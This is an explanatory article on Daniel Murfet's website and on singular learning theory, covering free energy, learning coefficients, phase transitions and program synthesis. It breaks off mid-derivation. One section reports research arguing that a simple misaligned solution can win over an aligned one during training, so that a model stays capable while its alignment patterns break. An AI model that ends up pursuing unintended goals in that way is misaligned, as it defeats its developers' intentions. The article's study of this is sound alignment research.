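# The Rising Sea: Daniel Murfet's notes on mathematics, logic and learning theory

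## What is The Rising Sea, and what is on it?

The Rising Sea is the personal website of Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked for years on logic and algebraic geometry (the study of shapes that polynomial equations define) and now works on AI safety. The site contains the notes he took as a PhD student, notes and slides from his talks, his students' theses, a lecture course and a few short pages on logic, computation and politics. Nearly all of it dates from 2022 or earlier. Some of the later items are about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems.

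Murfet did his PhD under Amnon Neeman at the Australian National University and later joined the University of Melbourne. The site's welcome page (Murfet, 2016) still lists Melbourne as his only employer, which is out of date. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a first-person biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit. A Sydney seminar notice from November 2025 still had "University of Melbourne" under his name, but in the abstract, *Geometry of Prediction in Large Language Models*, Murfet (2025) described what "we" are doing at Timaeus. He may have kept some tie to the university after leaving his job there.

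His position has changed again since then, though nothing on The Rising Sea shows it. In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute started a larger non-profit, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) In its launch post, Resolution lists Murfet among the founding team and says he left a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, so the biography seems to be right about the job. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hope to raise an initial $100–150 million.

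### The title

The name comes from Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s and later described his way of working in a long memoir, *Récoltes et semailles*. nLab, a wiki on mathematics and physics, quotes two metaphors from the memoir. In the first, someone opens a nut by soaking it for weeks or months, rather than striking it, until the shell gives way under the hand. In the second, the unknown thing is a stretch of hard ground at the edge of the water: "the sea advances insensibly in silence, nothing seems to happen, nothing moves", but eventually the water surrounds the ground. Murfet quotes the second metaphor on his welcome page and says he learned it from an article by Colin McLarty on simplicity and generality in Grothendieck's work.

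A mathematician using this method develops a general theory, one easy definition and lemma at a time, until the hard problem is a special case and the answer follows in a few lines, rather than attacking the problem directly. Murfet's notes contain an example. Serre duality is a theorem that pairs certain algebraic invariants of a geometric space, and one set of notes follows the proof in Robin Hartshorne's standard textbook, which starts from explicit calculations on one family of spaces. Another set treats Neeman's version of a far broader duality theorem. Neeman's proof gets the main step from Brown representability, a general theorem about categories (systems of objects and the maps between them) with no geometry in its statement, which Murfet works through in a third set.

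The method has a price. The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014), a blog post on Grothendieck, quotes a letter of 1986 in which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre asked him why he had largely stopped doing mathematics. Serre wondered whether there was some deeper reason than tiredness at carrying "so many thousands of pages", and went on to recall how Grothendieck dissolved problems in a rising tide of general theories. Anyone who opens the notes on Murfet's site will see what Serre meant about the pages. (Ravi Vakil's textbook on algebraic geometry is also called *The Rising Sea*. It is a separate work.)

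### The parts of the site

On the short welcome page, Murfet lists his interests as algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and deep learning (the study and use of large neural networks). He also links to his papers, his code, a video channel and the seminars he held at metauni, a network of virtual spaces built on the gaming platform Roblox and the chat service Discord.

The news list comes next. It has eleven master's theses by Murfet's students, from October 2017 to October 2022, along with a summer project on the protein-folding program AlphaFold and eight papers. The list shows roughly when his interests shifted. One of the two theses from 2017 is about Turing machines in logic, and the other is about a topic in pure algebra. The first thesis with neural networks in its title is Liam Carroll's, from October 2021, and two more followed in 2022. Neural networks appear earlier in the papers.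 One on a variant of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, appeared at a machine learning conference in 2020, and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* came out in October of that year.

The talks run from October 2015 to July 2022. Most of the 38 entries have notes or slides, and some have video. Murfet also lists a three-lecture mini-course he gave in Korea in January 2016. Only four of the 38 titles mention deep learning, artificial intelligence or AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The earliest, *Linear logic and deep learning*, is from June 2016, so his interest in the subject is older than the theses suggest. Linear logic tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption, and Murfet came to machine learning partly through it.

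The PhD notes are the largest part by far. Murfet (2016) sorts them into algebraic geometry (25 sets), commutative algebra (10), and category theory and noncommutative algebra (20), and adds his handwritten notes on the opening sections of Hartshorne. He says that most of the results come "from one book or another". One item is a translation, made in 2003 with the help of Tamah Murfet, of Grothendieck's introduction to the first volume of his treatise on algebraic geometry.

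The remaining parts are small. A course page has notes and videos for a class on metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance, and Hilbert spaces, which also have a notion of angle. Another page belongs to a reading group on proof-nets, which are drawings of proofs in linear logic as networks of connected steps. The group planned two meetings. The first was to cover what a proof-net is and how to remove the detours from one, a process called cut-elimination. The second was to cover a restricted version of the logic in which cut-elimination always finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the proof. The last small part is a reading list on computation, with headings for proof theory, complexity, category theory and physics. Murfet credits his interest in computation to the work of Jean-Yves Girard, the logician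 who invented linear logic.

The dates printed on these pages are unreliable. The news page is dated 26 December 2015 but has items from seven years later. The proof-nets page is dated October 2015, although the group met in April 2016. The welcome page, dated 3 January 2016, mentions the metauni seminars, which first appear in the news in about 2021. The items themselves are more reliable, and the newest are two master's theses from October 2022. A copy of the site stored in May 2026 has nothing later. An nLab entry last revised in May 2024 describes the site as inactive but recommends its notes as "nice and reliable".

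### Mass surveillance

One page on The Rising Sea, *Mass Surveillance* (2015), is unrelated to teaching or research. Murfet writes in two sentences that mass surveillance threatens the free inquiry mathematics depends on, and that mathematics supplies tools to both sides. Machine learning helps people conduct surveillance, and encryption helps people avoid it.

He then links to an essay that he wrote with Nils Carqueville, a friend and co-author, soon after the Snowden leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had given journalists a large collection of secret documents that revealed extensive spying by the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Other mathematicians also saw this as a matter for their profession, and in 2014 the American Mathematical Society published *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* in its journal.

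Murfet's second point is weaker than his first. Almost every modern technology is mathematical in some sense, so it takes a further argument to show that mathematicians in particular have a duty, and he doesn't claim on the page that they do. In 2015 he treated machine learning as a tool that governments might misuse, and he didn't discuss the possibility that an AI system could itself behave in ways its makers did not intend. He also makes no argument about AI alignment, the field he left his university to work in, in the rest of the site's pages, news items or descriptions of notes.

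### Singularities, networks and loss

Most of the learning theory on the site rests on a link between algebraic geometry and neural networks, and both halves need some explanation.

Algebraic geometry begins with the solution sets of polynomial equations. For example, the equation x² + y² = 1 defines a circle. The circle is smooth, meaning that any small piece of it looks like a straight line under enough magnification. The equation xy = 0 holds whenever x or y is zero, so its solutions form two straight lines that cross at the origin. No amount of magnification makes the crossing look like a single line. A point like this, where a solution set is not smooth, is called a singularity. A point on a curve f(x, y) = 0 can be singular only if the slopes of f in the x and y directions are both zero there. For f = xy those slopes are y and x, which are both zero at the origin. For the circle they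 are 2x and 2y, which are both zero only at the origin. The origin is not on the circle, so the circle has no singularities.

Murfet studied singularities well before he worked on learning. Many of his talks are about matrix factorisations, which are ways of splitting a polynomial into a product of two matrices. Some polynomials can be split this way even though they don't factor into smaller polynomials. For example, x² + y² has no factors over the real numbers, but the matrix with rows (x, y) and (−y, x) times the matrix with rows (x, −y) and (y, x) equals x² + y² times the identity matrix. All such factorisations are trivial near a smooth point of the set where the polynomial is zero, so the nontrivial ones carry information about the singularities.

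A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple step, which multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and Murfet notes that the best models of human language have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and training is the search for parameters that make it small. This is usually done by stochastic gradient descent, in which the computer takes a random handful of examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats with new examples.

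A small example shows where singularities come in. A "network" with two parameters, a and b, multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and the right answer is always 0. The average squared error is then a²b² times a constant that depends on the inputs. If the constant is 1 and training starts from a = 1 and b = 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and its slopes are 2ab² = 0.5 for a and 2a²b = 1 for b. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each parameter gives a = 0.95 and b = 0.4, which lowers the loss to about 0.14. After many more steps, b is almost zero and a has settled near 0.86. If the starting values are swapped, a goes to zero instead. The two trained networks have different parameters but compute the same function.

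The parameter settings with zero loss are those where ab = 0. They form the pair of crossing lines from before, with a singularity where the lines meet. Real networks also have singularities, on a much larger scale. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out what singularities imply for learning and called his theory singular learning theory.

Geometers' standard way of dealing with singularities is resolution, which replaces the solution set with a smooth one that agrees with it away from the singular points. The basic step is the blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of all directions through it. Two lines that cross have different directions at the crossing, so the blow-up separates them. Murfet's PhD notes include a set on blowing up, and he has since returned to the subject in his work on AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that a researcher at Resolution directed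 a group of AI agents that formalised resolution of singularities in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing, and it produced some 600,000 lines. The team wants to use the result to automate research into how the geometry of the loss affects generalisation, which is how well a network does on examples outside its training data.

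## What do the notes teach about deep learning?

The items on The Rising Sea about deep learning and the geometry behind it include three talks and a preprint. *Mathematics of AlphaGo* is a colloquium talk from November 2019. The preprint *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues) came out in October 2020. *Theory of Deep Learning*, from January 2021, is a general introduction on video, and *Introduction to singularity theory*, from March 2021, is a talk with notes.

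Murfet drew the theory together in a November 2023 lecture, *Algorithms as Phases* (Murfet, 2023). The lecture is not on The Rising Sea, but his student William Troiani hosts the slides, which link back to a thesis on the site. Part of the lecture covers logic, and the rest builds up Watanabe's singular learning theory from ordinary Bayesian statistics.

### Free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting w of some parameters. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which gives the probability of each setting before any data arrive. After n observations, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each w by the probability of the data under w, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which gives the updated probability of each w.

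The rescaling divides by a number Z, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

Z = ∫ p(data | w) φ(w) dw

The free energy is F = −log Z, where log is the natural logarithm. A low free energy means the data were probable under the model as a whole, so a Bayesian choosing between two models picks the one with the lower free energy.

Suppose in one model a coin is fair, and in another its chance of heads is an unknown w, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. After two heads, Z is 1/4 for the fair model and ∫w² dw = 1/3 for the flexible one, so the flexible model has the lower free energy (1.10 against 1.39). After a head and then a tail, Z is still 1/4 for the fair model but ∫w(1 − w) dw = 1/6 for the flexible one, so the fair model has the lower free energy. With w = 1/2, the flexible model fits this result just as well, but most of its prior is on values of w that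 fit worse.

For a neural network, Murfet assumes that the right answer is the network's output plus random noise with a fixed variance. The negative logarithm of the data's probability is then half the total squared error plus a constant, so the settings that make the data most probable have the lowest loss.

### The learning coefficient

For a model with d parameters and plenty of data, the classical formula is

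F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

where L is the average loss per example at the best setting. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second measures its complexity. The second term comes from how precisely the data determine the parameters. With n examples, each parameter is uncertain over a range about 1/√n wide, so the share of the prior that remains plausible is about n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n.

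This reasoning fails if the data leave some parameters free. In the small network from the previous section, the output depends only on the product ab, so no amount of data can distinguish between the settings where b = 0. Watanabe proved a formula that covers such cases:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The number λ is the learning coefficient. It is at most d/2 if some setting of the model matches the true distribution exactly, and for neural networks it is usually smaller. The full statement is

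F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity and R is a random term that settles down to a fixed distribution as n grows. The theorem has technical conditions, one of which is that the best setting lies inside the parameter space and not on its edge.

To find λ, let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the lowest possible loss. After n examples, a setting with K(w) = 10/n is about 22,000 times less probable than the best one, if the two are equally likely under the prior. The plausible settings are therefore roughly those with K(w) below 1/n. If the volume of settings with K(w) < t is proportional to t^λ, then the volume of plausible settings is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), and −log(n^(−λ)) = λ log n. The table shows four examples, with every parameter between −1 and 1.

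| K | d/2 | Volume where K < t | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 2t^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1/2 | 2t^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 1 | πt | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1 | 4t^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/t)) | 1/2 | 2 |

If K = w², then K < t when w is between −√t and √t, a range of length 2√t. If K = w⁴, the range is wider because the loss is flatter near its minimum. At t = 0.0001, the length is 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴.

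The function a²b² is zero on the pair of crossing lines from the previous section, and the settings with K < t form a thin cross around them. Where a and b are both positive, the area is √t plus the integral of √t/a from √t to 1, which comes to √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)). The other three quadrants have the same area. The factor √t gives λ = 1/2, compared with the classical value of 1 for two parameters, and the logarithm gives m = 2. With 1,000 examples, the two complexity terms come to 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52, compared with 6.91 in the classical formula.

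Murfet and Wei's preprint defines λ through an integral, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. The integral becomes infinite at certain negative values of z, and the one nearest zero is −λ. When K is w², the integral is proportional to 1/(2z + 1), which is infinite at z = −1/2, so λ is 1/2. When K is a²b², the integral is proportional to 1/(2z + 1)², so λ is still 1/2, and m is the power, 2.

This method gives λ directly when K is a product of powers, and blow-ups bring other functions into that form. For K = a² + b², substituting b = au gives a²(1 + u²), where u gives the direction from the origin, and the change of variables adds a factor of |a|. The integral is then proportional to 1/(2z + 2), so λ = 1. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable blow-ups always exist. They are hard to carry out in high dimensions, however, so mathematicians know λ exactly for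 only a few kinds of network.

### Phases and the critical dataset size

Watanabe's formula also applies to individual regions of the parameter space, each around a different way of solving the problem. Murfet calls these regions phases. Each phase has its own lowest loss and λ, and the phase with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. As n grows, a different phase may come to have the lowest free energy, and he calls this a phase transition.

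Suppose that phase α is simple but inaccurate and phase β is complex but accurate. Moving from α to β lowers the loss by ΔL and raises the learning coefficient by Δλ. If the constant terms cancel, as Murfet assumes in the lecture, the two free energies are equal when

n ΔL = Δλ log n, or n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

Since n/log n increases when n is above e (about 2.7), this equation has one solution in that range if Δλ/ΔL is also above e. That solution is the critical dataset size.

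With Δλ = 2 and ΔL = 0.05, for example, α and β are equally probable when n/log n = 40, which happens at n ≈ 215. After 100 examples, β's better fit adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to its log odds against α, but its complexity subtracts 2 × log 100 ≈ 9.2, so α is about 67 times as probable as β. After 400 examples, the fit adds 20 and the complexity subtracts about 12, so β is about 3,000 times as probable as α.

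Transitions go from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex, more accurate ones. If one phase is both simpler and more accurate, it is favoured at every n and there is no transition. A third phase may also be favoured over both α and β around the critical size, hiding the switch between them. The formula is only reliable for large n, and theory alone doesn't show whether a few hundred examples are enough.

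### The 2020 preprint

Murfet and colleagues argued in 2020 that other researchers were using classical tools on models that violate the tools' assumptions. In a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero, doubling the weights into one unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so the loss is flat in at least one direction at every useful setting of the weights. The classical derivation approximates the posterior with a bell curve, which involves dividing by a number that is zero whenever the loss is flat in some direction.

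This bears on why large networks work at all. The classical formula penalises a network with a billion parameters so heavily for its complexity that a statistician should almost never choose one. With λ in place of d/2, the penalty may be far smaller. Watanabe also proved that the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n above the minimum, so a smaller λ means better generalisation, which is what "good" refers to in the title.

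Murfet and his co-authors ran two sets of small experiments. In the first, they trained networks with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers, and averaged predictions over posterior samples of the last layer or the last two. The error above the minimum falls roughly as C/n, and they measured C. In one version, C was about 3.1 when they sampled two layers, 3.2 when they sampled one, 5.3 for the ordinary trained network, and over 1,100 for a bell curve on the last layer. But they had expected the bell curve to be sound for the last layer alone, so singularities may not fully explain its failure.

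In the second set, they estimated λ for a network with 21 parameters, where the classical value is 10.5. They had predicted that λ would rise with the complexity of the target function, and their estimates for three increasingly complex targets were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. This is weak support for the prediction, because the total rise is about the same as the standard deviation of the first estimate (0.027). The difference between all three estimates and the classical value is much more striking.

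### Networks do not learn by Bayesian updating

The main objection to all this is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by computing a posterior. A posterior covers every parameter setting at once and changes as the number of examples n grows, while gradient descent moves a single setting through many small steps, often on a fixed set of examples. The posterior can jump between distant regions, but gradient descent may never get from one to the other. Murfet and colleagues put this gap first on their list of open problems in 2020.

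*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau, Murfet and colleagues, 2023) compares the two processes in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them to two, and estimates the original six from those two. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

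The network has 18 parameters, so the classical value of λ would be 9. The true value is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon fixes three more numbers, each worth 1/2. The loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048. Chen and colleagues calculated from the free energy formula that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when they sampled from it they saw the switch between 600 and 700. (Murfet has since said that the constant terms matter at this scale, so the simplified equation above should not be expected to give the same answer.)

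They then trained the network by gradient descent. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values that matched solutions they had already classified, and then dropped. With each drop, the estimated λ jumped. They proposed that every such transition in training has a Bayesian transition "standing behind" it. But a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training, since they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest transition in the posterior. They also started some runs at a high-loss solution to make transitions easier to see. The experiment supports a link between the two processes, but only in one tiny network.

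Later work has strengthened the link without proving it in general. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, describes a study by Liam Carroll and others of transformers that learn to solve regression problems. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorised one with a higher λ. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. They concluded that, with reasonable training settings, its final distribution resembles a posterior modified to account for which regions it can reach. In January 2026, Murfet and his co-authors still called the link conjectural in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*.

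Murfet has another reply, which doesn't depend on gradient descent being Bayesian. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he told Filan that λ describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. It could therefore be a useful measurement of a trained network.

### The research in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 nobody could estimate λ for a large network. Researchers now estimate it by nudging a trained network's weights at random, while pulling them back towards their trained values, and recording how much the loss rises on average. Murfet told Filan that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about this, but the estimates turned out to be accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters in one simple family where the true λ is known. He said he had no idea whether the absolute values were right for language models.

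Much of the newer work uses the same sampling method to look for structure inside networks. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the susceptibility, which measures how one part of a network responds to a slight change in the data, such as a little more computer code. Murfet co-authored the paper, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. Researchers can calculate susceptibilities from the random nudges without retraining the network. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the strongest pattern in the susceptibilities accounted for over 95% of the variation and followed the boundaries between words. The second accounted for under 2%, but in all four training runs it picked out the group of components that continue sequences from earlier in the text. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then found responses to hundreds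 of patterns in a language model with 14 million parameters.

A team at UCLA has tested the approach on a larger model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies how a billion-parameter model matches brackets. The team first identified the components involved by removing parts of the model and seeing what broke. Estimates of λ ranked the components in a similar order of importance, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The team also found that the standard sampling method moved weights by several times their usual size and changed the model's predictions. Estimates from that method may therefore not describe the trained network.

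### Why Murfet thinks it matters for alignment

Developers align AI systems largely by shaping the training data, for example with human feedback on the system's answers. Murfet told Filan that some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, explain a great deal and may end up deep in the network, while the patterns developers add to make a system behave well may be shallower. If conditions change after training, the shallow patterns could break first, leaving a system that is still capable but no longer does what people want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a related argument using the calculation above, with α as a simple, misaligned solution and β as a complex, aligned one. Even if β is the single best fit to the data, the posterior favours α until n reaches the critical size. Human values have many exceptions and edge cases, so a shortcut that works on most training examples could well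 be simpler than an aligned solution. They conclude that developers need to understand how data shape the inside of a network, because behavioural tests can't distinguish two solutions that act alike on those tests.

The argument shows how misalignment could arise, but not how likely it is. It assumes that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning, and the aligned solution wins if there is enough data. Murfet told Filan that it was unclear whether phases matter in very large models, and that his account of how the theory might help with alignment did not have "a lot of support right now". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two further objections. The first is that practical methods may be enough without theory, as they have been for making AI more capable. They reply that steam engineers managed without theory until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents. The second,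 which they admit is quite plausible, is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach. Murfet also worries that a better theory could help people build more powerful systems. He thought the risk was worth taking in 2024, but said he would have to reconsider if AI progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

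## How did Murfet get from logic to learning?

Murfet's interest in computation comes mainly from linear logic, and derivatives led him from there to machine learning. The logicians Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier had worked out how to differentiate programs, much as one differentiates functions in calculus. Murfet and his student James Clift asked what such a derivative computes. Gradient descent uses derivatives, so their answer also gave them a way to learn programs from examples.

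### The number 2 as a proof

*Logic and linear algebra* (Murfet, 2014) introduces a less familiar tradition in logic, which studies all the proofs of a statement and how they are related, not just whether it is true. Murfet compares a statement to a differential equation. Asking whether the statement is true is like asking whether the equation has a solution, and the collection of proofs is like the space of solutions.

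In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption any number of times. In linear logic, which Girard introduced in the 1980s, a proof must use each assumption exactly once unless it is marked with "!". The formula A ⊸ B means that using A once yields B.

The statement that !(A ⊸ A) implies A ⊸ A is obviously true, but it has many proofs. One proof starts with an A and uses the assumption A ⊸ A twice, each time getting another A. Logicians treat this proof as the number 2, and a proof that uses the assumption three times as the number 3.

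Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof is a program, and the statement it proves describes the program's inputs and outputs. The proof above is a program that takes a function f and returns the function that applies f twice. If f adds 3 to a number, the returned function adds 6.

To run the program, one joins it to its input with the cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma proved elsewhere. Here the lemma is f, and cut-elimination removes it by putting a copy of f in each of the two places where the main proof used its assumption. The resulting direct proof, which applies f twice in a row, is the program's output. Gerhard Gentzen discovered cut-elimination while trying to show that arithmetic is consistent, long before anyone used it as a model of computing.

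Murfet was studying this process closely in April 2016. The plan in The Rising Sea's *Reading group on proof-nets* (2015) uses numbers like the one above as its first examples of proof-nets. It then covers the strong normalisation theorem, which guarantees that cut-elimination always finishes, and the sequentialisation theorem, which identifies the networks that come from step-by-step proofs. Several step-by-step proofs can give the same net, because a net leaves out some arbitrary choices about the order of the steps.

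In his introduction to linear logic, Murfet also turns proofs into maps between vector spaces. The function f becomes a matrix M, and the number 2 becomes the operation that sends M to M². This operation has a derivative. If M changes slightly in the direction of a matrix N, then M² changes at the rate NM + MN, which is 2MN for ordinary numbers. Each term replaces one of the two uses of M with N, so the derivative of a program is a sum over the places where the program uses its input.

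### Differentiating a Turing machine

The talks on the site show how the subject developed. *Two odd things about computation* dates from October 2015, and *Linear logic and deep learning*, with Huiyi Hu, from June 2016. Murfet and Clift spoke on *Derivatives of proofs in linear logic* in May 2017, and in November 2018 Murfet lectured in Beijing on *Derivatives of Turing machines and inductive inference*.

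A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. In *Encodings of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (2018), Clift and Murfet translated these machines into proofs. They then differentiated the proofs in a second paper. In that paper, Murfet thanks Hu for explaining machine learning to him and for working on early versions of the ideas.

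A symbol on a tape is either A or B, so it can't change by a small amount. Clift and Murfet (2019), in *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic*, get around this by replacing the symbol with a probability distribution, such as A with probability 1 − h and B with probability h. Running the machine then gives a distribution over outputs. If f(h) is the probability that the output differs from the original one, the derivative is the rate at which f grows as h increases from zero.

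The answer depends on how the uncertainty passes through the machine. The standard method is to draw the symbol once and then run the machine as usual. This gives a derivative that depends only on which function the machine computes, not on how the machine computes it. In linear logic, the natural method is to draw a new symbol every time the machine uses that input. Clift and Murfet call the resulting probabilities naive, because they are calculated as if dependent quantities were independent. Clift and Murfet proved that Ehrhard and Regnier's derivative is the rate of change of these naive probabilities, for a class of proofs that includes their Turing machines.

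One of their examples is a machine that shifts a string of letters to the left by the number of places shown on a counter, filling the gap with As. Suppose that the string has three letters and the last two are A. An observer is nearly sure that the counter is 0, but gives probability h to its being 2. The observer is also nearly sure that the first letter is B, but gives probability k to its being A. The probability that the string still starts with B at the end is

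- (1 − h)(1 − k) by the standard method
- (1 − h)²(1 − k) by the naive method, which in effect consults the counter twice.

When h and k are close to zero, the naive probability of ending with an A grows twice as fast with h as with k. The derivative reflects the machine's greater use of the counter than of the letter. The naive method also gives probability 2h(1 − h) to a shift of one place, even though neither value of the counter could produce that shift.

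Now suppose the observer learns that the final string starts with A, and uses gradient descent to revise both beliefs from h = k = 0.05. With standard probabilities, both beliefs change equally, and the observer concludes that the counter was 2 and the first letter was A. With naive probabilities, the observer concludes that the counter was 2 and does not change the belief about the letter, which also fits the evidence.

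Another reason to use naive probabilities is speed. When the unknown is a whole program, each step of gradient descent takes time exponential in the program's length with standard probabilities, but polynomial with naive ones.

### Programs as points in a continuous space

A universal Turing machine reads the code of another machine from a tape and simulates it. If each entry in the code is a probability distribution, the possible codes form a continuous space, with ordinary programs at its corners. Program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces given examples, then becomes a search through this space for points where the loss is zero.

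Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, connected this search to Watanabe's theory. They measure the loss by a function K that is never negative and is zero at the exact solutions. The slopes of any such function are all zero at a solution, so every solution is a singularity of K by their definition. It is more informative that K is typically degenerate at a solution, meaning it is flat even to second order in some directions. The classical formulas then fail, and the learning coefficient λ replaces half the parameter count.

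Their main example is a program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The code has six rules, one for each combination of three symbols and two states. Each rule has five free parameters, for 30 in total, so the classical value of λ would be 15. But many of the parameters make no difference. For instance, if the machine only moves right, it never rereads what it has written, so the 12 parameters that control its writing can vary without affecting the result. Clift and colleagues found a family of solutions with 14 free parameters, which shows that λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8.

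Clift and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling from the posterior, and got values from 3.2 to 8.1 depending on the maximum string length and a sampler setting. All of these are far below 15, though the estimates are rough. The highest had a standard deviation of 3.5, and the researchers said they were not aiming for accuracy.

The paper also has a theorem that relates λ to the length of a program. If M states and N symbols are available, and the shortest solution uses M′ of the states and N′ of the symbols, then

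λ ≤ ½(M + N)M′N′

so a problem with a short solution has a small λ. Half the parameter count is ½(M + N)MN, however, so the theorem only improves on the classical value when the solution leaves some states or symbols unused.

Murfet's use of "phase" for a program also comes from this work. In a physical computer, a stored program is a stable region of many similar microscopic states, which physicists call a phase. Similarly, the posterior's probability gathers in regions around particular programs. Some of these regions may belong to programs that are wrong but simple. Clift and colleagues call them "siren minima" and suggest, without testing it, that they are one reason attempts to learn programs by gradient descent so often get stuck.

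Tom Waring's master's thesis, *Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics*, followed in October 2021. It is the first reference in Murfet's 2023 lecture *Algorithms as Phases*.

### Attention over triples

Murfet also tried to bring logic into neural networks directly. A transformer processes a list of items, such as the words in a text, and uses attention to determine how much each item draws on each of the others. It represents each item as a list of numbers and scores a pair of items by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (Clift, Doryn and colleagues, 2019) added a form of attention that scores triples. (A 2-simplex is a triangle, which connects three points as a line connects two.) A simple way to score a triple is to multiply the matching numbers from all three lists and add the products.

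Triples are a natural choice for logic, because a step of reasoning often combines two premises into a conclusion. Clift and colleagues tested the design in BoxWorld, a puzzle game in which keys open boxes that contain more keys. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and concluded that the new attention helped it with logical reasoning. One game is a narrow test. The design also takes a lot of computation, because a list of 1,000 items has a million ordered pairs but a billion ordered triples.

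Nearly six years later, Roy, Chou and Duvvuri (2025), at Meta and the University of Texas at Austin, applied the idea to language models in *Fast and Simplex*. They wrote an efficient implementation and compared models of similar size trained on the same amount of text. The models with attention over triples did better on mathematics, coding, reasoning and logic. They also report a better exponent in the scaling law, the formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. This matters more than a fixed improvement because the advantage grows with scale. But scoring triples takes extra computation, and the comparison holds only text and model size fixed, so it doesn't show that the design is better for a given amount of computation. Work on the idea continued in August 2026, when *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) appeared.

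### Learning as construction

In the logic section of *Algorithms as Phases*, Murfet asks whether large language models reason and, if so, how that reasoning emerges during training. He starts from the idea that a proof is a construction, so its structure is that of the steps that build it. Training also builds something, as in Alan Turing's 1948 description of "unorganised machines", a kind of neural network that becomes organised through contact with data. If a trained network is a program and training is its construction, the learning process might have a logical structure too.

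Murfet proposes a chain of correspondences that would make this precise. The structure of a learning process corresponds to the structure of singularities, as in Watanabe's theory. Singularities correspond to equations among the derivatives of the loss. These equations correspond to equations in differential linear logic, which adds Ehrhard and Regnier's derivative to linear logic. The equations in the logic correspond to the structure of algorithms.

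In 2023 this was a research plan. Murfet expected that features of a program such as symmetry and modularity would be visible in the geometry, "but we lack examples". He wanted to start with logic because people already understand what structure means there. A theory that worked for proofs and programs might then give hints about neural networks, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

### What Murfet and Troiani have proved

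Murfet and Troiani supplied some of the missing links in *Programs as Singularities* (2025, revised September 2026). They again use a universal machine that reads a program's code, but now treat the uncertainty as noise. Each time the machine reads an entry i, it gets the wrong symbol with some small probability. For each input x, they count the ways a single misreading of entry i leads to a wrong answer and call this number gᵢ(x).

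They then study a polynomial H, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. Near a correct program, H equals the excess loss up to constant factors, so it has the same learning coefficient. They proved that

½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)

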